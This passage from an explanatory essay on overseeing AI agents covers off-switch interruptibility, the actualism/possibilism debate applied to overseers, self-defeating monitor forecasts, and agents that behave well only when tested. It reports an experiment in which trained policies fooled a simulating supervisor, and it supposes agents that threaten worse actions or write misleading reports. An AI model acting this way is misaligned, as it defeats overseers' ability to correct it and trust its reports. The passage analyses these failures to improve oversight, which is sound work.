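| Empirical Sarsa | The one that really happens | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None; compares total rewards | Yes | No |

The learners that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, because they ignore anything that changes their actions, including their own drunkenness. How a learner behaves here depends on which next action its scores assume. Earlier researchers had explained the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa by whether a method learns about the policy it is following (*on-policy*) or another one (*off-policy*), but both versions of Sarsa in the table are on-policy and they behave in opposite ways.

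Developers can avoid this trade-off. If they record the action the agent intended and treat the drunken stumbling as part of the environment, Q-learning avoids the whisky too. They can still treat the supervisor's interruptions as changes to the agent's actions, so the agent has no reason to touch the switch. This works only if the change depends on what the agent would do in the current state, so it wouldn't work for a supervisor who inspects the agent's whole policy.

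Ignoring interruptions isn't always desirable. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that stops every night at 2 a.m. It should leave its work in good order before then, so it has to expect the interruption without trying to prevent it. They also leave open whether every learning method, policy search in particular, can be made to ignore interruptions. This gap is significant because developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which are a form of policy search.

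### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers disagree about a similar question for people, which is whether Professor Procrastinate should accept a request to review a graduate student's paper before an important job talk. If she accepts and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, someone else will give the student mediocre comments, and the student will get a second-rate job. If she accepts and never writes the review, the student will get no job. She is able to write it, but if she accepts, she won't.

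According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Holly Smith introduced the case in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a version of it in 1986. *Possibilists* think Procrastinate should accept, because accepting is part of the best thing she could do. *Actualists*, including Jackson and Pargetter, think she should decline, because of what she would do after accepting. Possibilism resembles the best-case assumption, except that the best case is limited to what she could choose herself, and actualism resembles the own-continuation assumption.

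The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. It requires Procrastinate to accept even if the student's life depends on the review and she won't write it. Possibilists reply that her basic duty is to accept and write the review, but that she also has a conditional duty to decline if she won't write it. Critics also appeal to ordinary prudence, since it seems foolish for someone afraid of flying to buy a ticket for a plane they will never board, even though boarding would be best.

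Actualism seems to let people off too easily. Procrastinate escapes a duty just by being unreliable, and worse people escape more duties. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one person today, in which case he will kill nobody tomorrow. Actualism implies that he should kill the one person, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day.

Jackson and Pargetter's version gives Procrastinate a duty to decline and a duty to accept and write the review, and she can't fulfill both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their answer, which is that she can still do everything she ought to do. If she accepted and wrote the review, the assumption that she wouldn't write it would be false, so she would have had no duty to decline.

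On a middle position, *securitism*, Procrastinate's choice depends on what she can make sure of now. She should accept if deciding today to write the review would lead her to write it. If no decision today would have that effect, she should decline, treating her future self like another person whose behavior she can't control. Critics object that this still excuses people whose bad character puts the better outcome out of reach.

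Someone who oversees an agent is like a friend advising Procrastinate. The friend knows that Procrastinate won't write the review, and so should tell her to decline. Possibilists can accept this. They think the advice is false, but that giving it is the best thing the friend can do, much as one might tell a contrary child to turn left to get the child to turn right. So whichever side is right about Procrastinate, an overseer deciding whether to allow or stop an action should rely on a forecast of what the agent would do.

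The possibilist complaint is stronger in training. If developers score a first step by how badly the current agent would continue from it, the agent learns to avoid the task when it could have learned to do it well. Rashid and colleagues make much the same complaint about scoring text by how the reference model would finish it.

The murderer's case also shows how relying on an own-continuation forecast can reward threats. Suppose an agent will delete one folder if the overseer allows it, and will do something worse if the overseer refuses. If the overseer compares only these two forecasts, allowing the deletion looks better. The overseer should also consider options that take the next choice away from the agent, such as revoking its access before refusing the request.

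### Alarms that change the run

A monitor that acts on an own-continuation forecast changes the run that the forecast described. Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern thought any influential economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. Forecasts of heavy traffic can likewise fail because drivers respond by choosing another road. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines the general problem as a shift in the data caused by using the model.

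Later scholars showed that a forecast can sometimes take its own effects into account. Suppose 40% of a certain kind of run ends in harm when nobody looks at it. People inspect runs in proportion to the published risk $f$, and inspection always prevents the harm. The chance of harm after publishing $f$ is then

$$g(f) = 0.4\,(1-f)$$

A forecast of 0.4/1.4, or about 29%, is accurate because it prompts just enough inspections to leave the risk at that level. Such a forecast always exists if the actual risk changes continuously with the published forecast.

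Monitors with a fixed alarm threshold break that condition. If people inspect only runs with a published risk of at least 30%, and a run causes harm 40% of the time without inspection and never with it, then no published forecast is correct. A forecast of 30% or more triggers the inspection that prevents the harm, and any lower forecast is below the actual 40% risk.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that one can always efficiently find forecasts that influence outcomes and still match them in a rigorous statistical sense, but adds that such forecasts aren't always desirable. In the inspection example, the self-consistent forecast leaves a 29% chance of harm, while a false forecast of 100% would prevent all of it. As *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes, the purpose of forecasting illness is often to help doctors prevent it. The forecast's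 accuracy can then appear to fall because the treatment worked.

A safety monitor can avoid much of this problem by making a separate forecast for each available decision. One forecast gives the chance of harm if nobody intervenes, and others give the chance after a warning, a pause or a stop. None of them depends on which decision the monitor will make, so acting on them doesn't make them false. In the example, the forecasts are 40% without an inspection and 0% with one, and the overseer can weigh that difference against the drawbacks of inspecting.

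The forecasts after an intervention are harder to get, because someone has to try the intervention. Vasudev and colleagues, whose accurate failure predictor made agents worse, recommend a pilot with about 50 tasks, run both with and without interventions. The pilot estimates the rescue rate $r$ and the breakage rate $d$ from the previous section. Interventions help only when the share of runs that would fail anyway is above

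$$\frac{d}{r+d}$$

In their household pilot, this threshold was about 82%. A failure predictor with 23 times as many parameters was no more accurate, and they estimate that even perfect prediction would have raised success by at most 4 to 8 percentage points. An overseer therefore needs to know both how likely the agent is to fail and how it reacts to an alarm.

### Agents that differ from their records

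An own-continuation forecast also assumes that the agent will behave as it did before. A new model version, an unfamiliar task or a malicious instruction can make this false. The assumption can also be false if the agent behaves well only when it is being tested.

Langlois and Everitt built a small environment where this strategy pays. An agent chooses between doing a task in simulation or in reality, and the environment reverses the choice 10% of the time. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs the agent 3. The average rewards below follow from these rules:

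| Learner or strategy | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Honest strategy | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies, which search for the policy with the most reward, found the one that fools the supervisor. Any forecast based on the simulated runs would have put the chance of exploitation near zero. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning may be preferable here despite its low reward, because it exploits the flaw openly, so the supervisor can see that the reward needs fixing. The environment has only three states, so the experiment shows that training can produce this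 behavior, but not how often it would in a large model.

More testing doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier cost example, about 600 recorded uses of the command without harm would show with 95% confidence that the risk is below the 0.5% limit, but only if future uses resemble the recorded ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent behaves well only in tests, and that such an agent would cause harm half the time in real use. The chance of harm is then 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.002, or about 0.7%. The expected loss from allowing the command rises from 2 to 7, so stopping is now better. Another thousand clean tests would barely reduce the 1%, because an agent that recognizes tests would pass them too.

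This doesn't justify assuming the worst about every action. If a reliable later check would prevent 95% of harms, the expected loss is only about 0.35, and allowing the command is still reasonable. The check has to look at the real effects, such as which files changed, because an agent that can fool a simulation may also write a misleading report. For an irreversible action, the overseer needs a limit that doesn't depend on the agent's record, such as read-only access or a certificate like Baheri and Wei's, which covers any agent behind the filter. Reversible actions in real use can gradually provide better evidence than simulations, although an agent waiting for a more valuable opportunity would behave well there too.
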